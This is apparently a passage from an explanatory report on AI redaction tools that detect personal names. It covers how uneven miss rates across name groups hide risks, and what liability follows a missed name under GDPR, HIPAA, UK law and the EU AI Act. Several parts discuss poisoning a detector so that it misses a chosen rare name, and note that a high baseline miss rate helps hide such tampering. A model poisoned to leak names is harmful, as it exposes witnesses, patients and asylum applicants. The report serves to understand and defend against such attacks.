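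The differences between languages can be larger, as Privacy Filter's very low scores for Ukrainian and Farsi names in Uppala's tests suggest.

An average can hide such gaps. Suppose an archive contains 9,000 names from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority, and the software misses 1% of the first group and 4% of the second. It misses 130 names, so its overall recall is 98.7%. But if each person's name appears five times and misses are independent, the chance of being exposed at least once is 4.9% for someone in the majority and 18.5% for someone in the minority.

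A miss can also do more damage when a name is rare, because the name may belong to only one person in the country. In an asylum archive, an English-language detector may handle most of the names badly, so its recall on American news would be a poor guide for the agency.

Unequal error rates could also hide tampering. Suppose a tester puts a name into ten sentences and the detector misses it six times or more. If the detector normally misses such names 2% of the time, this would happen by chance in about one in 80 million tests, so the tester has good reason to investigate. If it normally misses them 40% of the time, this would happen by chance in 17% of tests, so the tester may attribute it to a known weakness.

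Rare names are also probably the easiest to hide by poisoning, but an attacker has less reason to tamper with a detector that already misses the name 40% of the time. An organisation that reduces these gaps protects the people its software now fails most often and makes a planted fault easier to see.

### What the law requires after a miss

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), text is pseudonymised only if nobody can link it to a specific person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. A file that still names Ben Morgan is therefore not pseudonymised for him. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. A recipient who can read Morgan's name would struggle to make that argument about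 him.

The GDPR puts most of the responsibility on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A controller that discloses a name by mistake must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the affected people. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches.

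The deadline for reporting a breach runs from when the organisation becomes aware of it, so if nobody notices a name that an attacker made the software miss, the breach goes unreported. An organisation that does notice may report it as an ordinary error. Courts are a partial exception, because data protection regulators cannot supervise their judicial work. Police files mostly come under a separate EU directive.

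In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA gives hospitals and insurers two methods for de-identifying records. They can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including the names of patients and their relatives, employers and household members, as long as they don't know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or they can have an expert determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. A record that still contains the patient's name does not satisfy the first method and would be hard to defend under the second.

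A hospital normally has up to 60 days to notify affected patients of a breach. The period starts when the hospital discovers the breach or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence, so failing to look doesn't extend the deadline. HIPAA doesn't let patients sue for damages themselves, although some state laws may.

HIPAA does not cover the Justice Department's files. Under the US Privacy Act, people can win damages from a federal agency only if it acted intentionally or wilfully, which is hard to prove when the agency blames haste. An agency that fears such claims may black out too much. Dent (2026) warns in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* that AI could lead agencies to withhold even more than they do now.

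UK law also covers people who exploit a redaction failure. Under section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller that de-identified it. The penalty is a fine, and the Act provides defences for people who act in the public interest or test whether the de-identification works.

This offence may be a poor fit for a missed name. The Act defines de-identified data as data that nobody can attribute to a specific person "without more". If a file still contains the name "Ben Morgan", a reader can identify him without further information, so a court might decide that reading it is not re-identification. Someone who broke into a system to alter the detector could face a more serious charge under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer's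 operation. An employee with permission to edit the model might argue that the change was authorised.

UK regulators can fine an organisation for a careless release. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom of information request with a spreadsheet that contained hidden data on all 9,483 of its officers and staff, including surnames, initials and roles. Some of them had reason to fear attacks by armed groups. The Information Commissioner's Office fined the police £750,000.

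### The EU's rule against poisoning

Unusually, the EU's AI Act mentions poisoning directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. Either attack could make a name detector miss someone.

The duty does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

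Even then, it will probably not cover most redaction tools. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research facts and apply the law. But according to recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, this should not extend to purely ancillary tasks, such as anonymising or pseudonymising court decisions. The lists for policing and asylum include uses such as judging the reliability of evidence and examining applications. They do not include removing names from a finished file or preparing hospital notes for research.

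A redaction tool could still come under the rules as part of a larger high-risk system. For example, if a program assessed asylum claims and also removed names from the files, its maker would have to protect the whole system. A tool that only removes names would probably not be covered, although a missed name could put an applicant in danger.

This exemption doesn't account for the harm a witness can suffer when their name is published. The argument for it is that a redaction tool makes no decision about anyone, since a court's judgment stays the same whether or not the software hides a witness's name. The GDPR fills some of the gap by requiring security appropriate to the risk for any personal data. It doesn't mention poisoning, so organisations and regulators have to work out which precautions are enough.

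### When the model came from someone else

Suppose a European hospital downloads a free name detector, pays a contractor to fine-tune it on patient notes and runs it on a cloud service. The detector misses Ben Morgan's name, and the hospital sends the notes to researchers who should not see it.

Morgan would usually claim first against the hospital, which is the controller. The contractor and the cloud company are processors, because they handle the data on the hospital's behalf. They are liable under the GDPR if they broke the rules for processors or ignored the hospital's instructions. If the hospital and the contractor are both responsible, Morgan can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other.

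Showing that a criminal had poisoned the model would not be enough to clear the hospital. In a 2023 case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that an attack by outsiders does not in itself excuse the controller, which has to prove that its security was appropriate. The court also held that a person's fear of having their data misused can count as damage. A hospital that had checked the model's source, tested it on its own patients' names and kept records would have a much better defence than one that had relied on the publisher's recall figure.

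The publisher of the free model is harder to hold legally responsible. It never received Morgan's data, so it is probably neither a controller nor a processor of his notes. Open licences also usually disclaim any warranty. Similarly, in the United States, a vendor that handles patient data for a hospital has its own legal duties under HIPAA, but a company that only publishes a model for others to download does not.

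The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. They would help Morgan only in some cases, because they cover injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not a loss of privacy on its own. They also exclude free, open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the software's defects.

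To hold anyone further up the supply chain responsible, the hospital would have to show where the fault came from. It would need the exact model file it downloaded, a copy of the fine-tuned model and the training examples the contractor used. If the original model finds Morgan's name and the fine-tuned one doesn't, the fault probably arose during fine-tuning, though it could still be an accident. Without those records, the hospital may have to pay for a fault somebody else planted.
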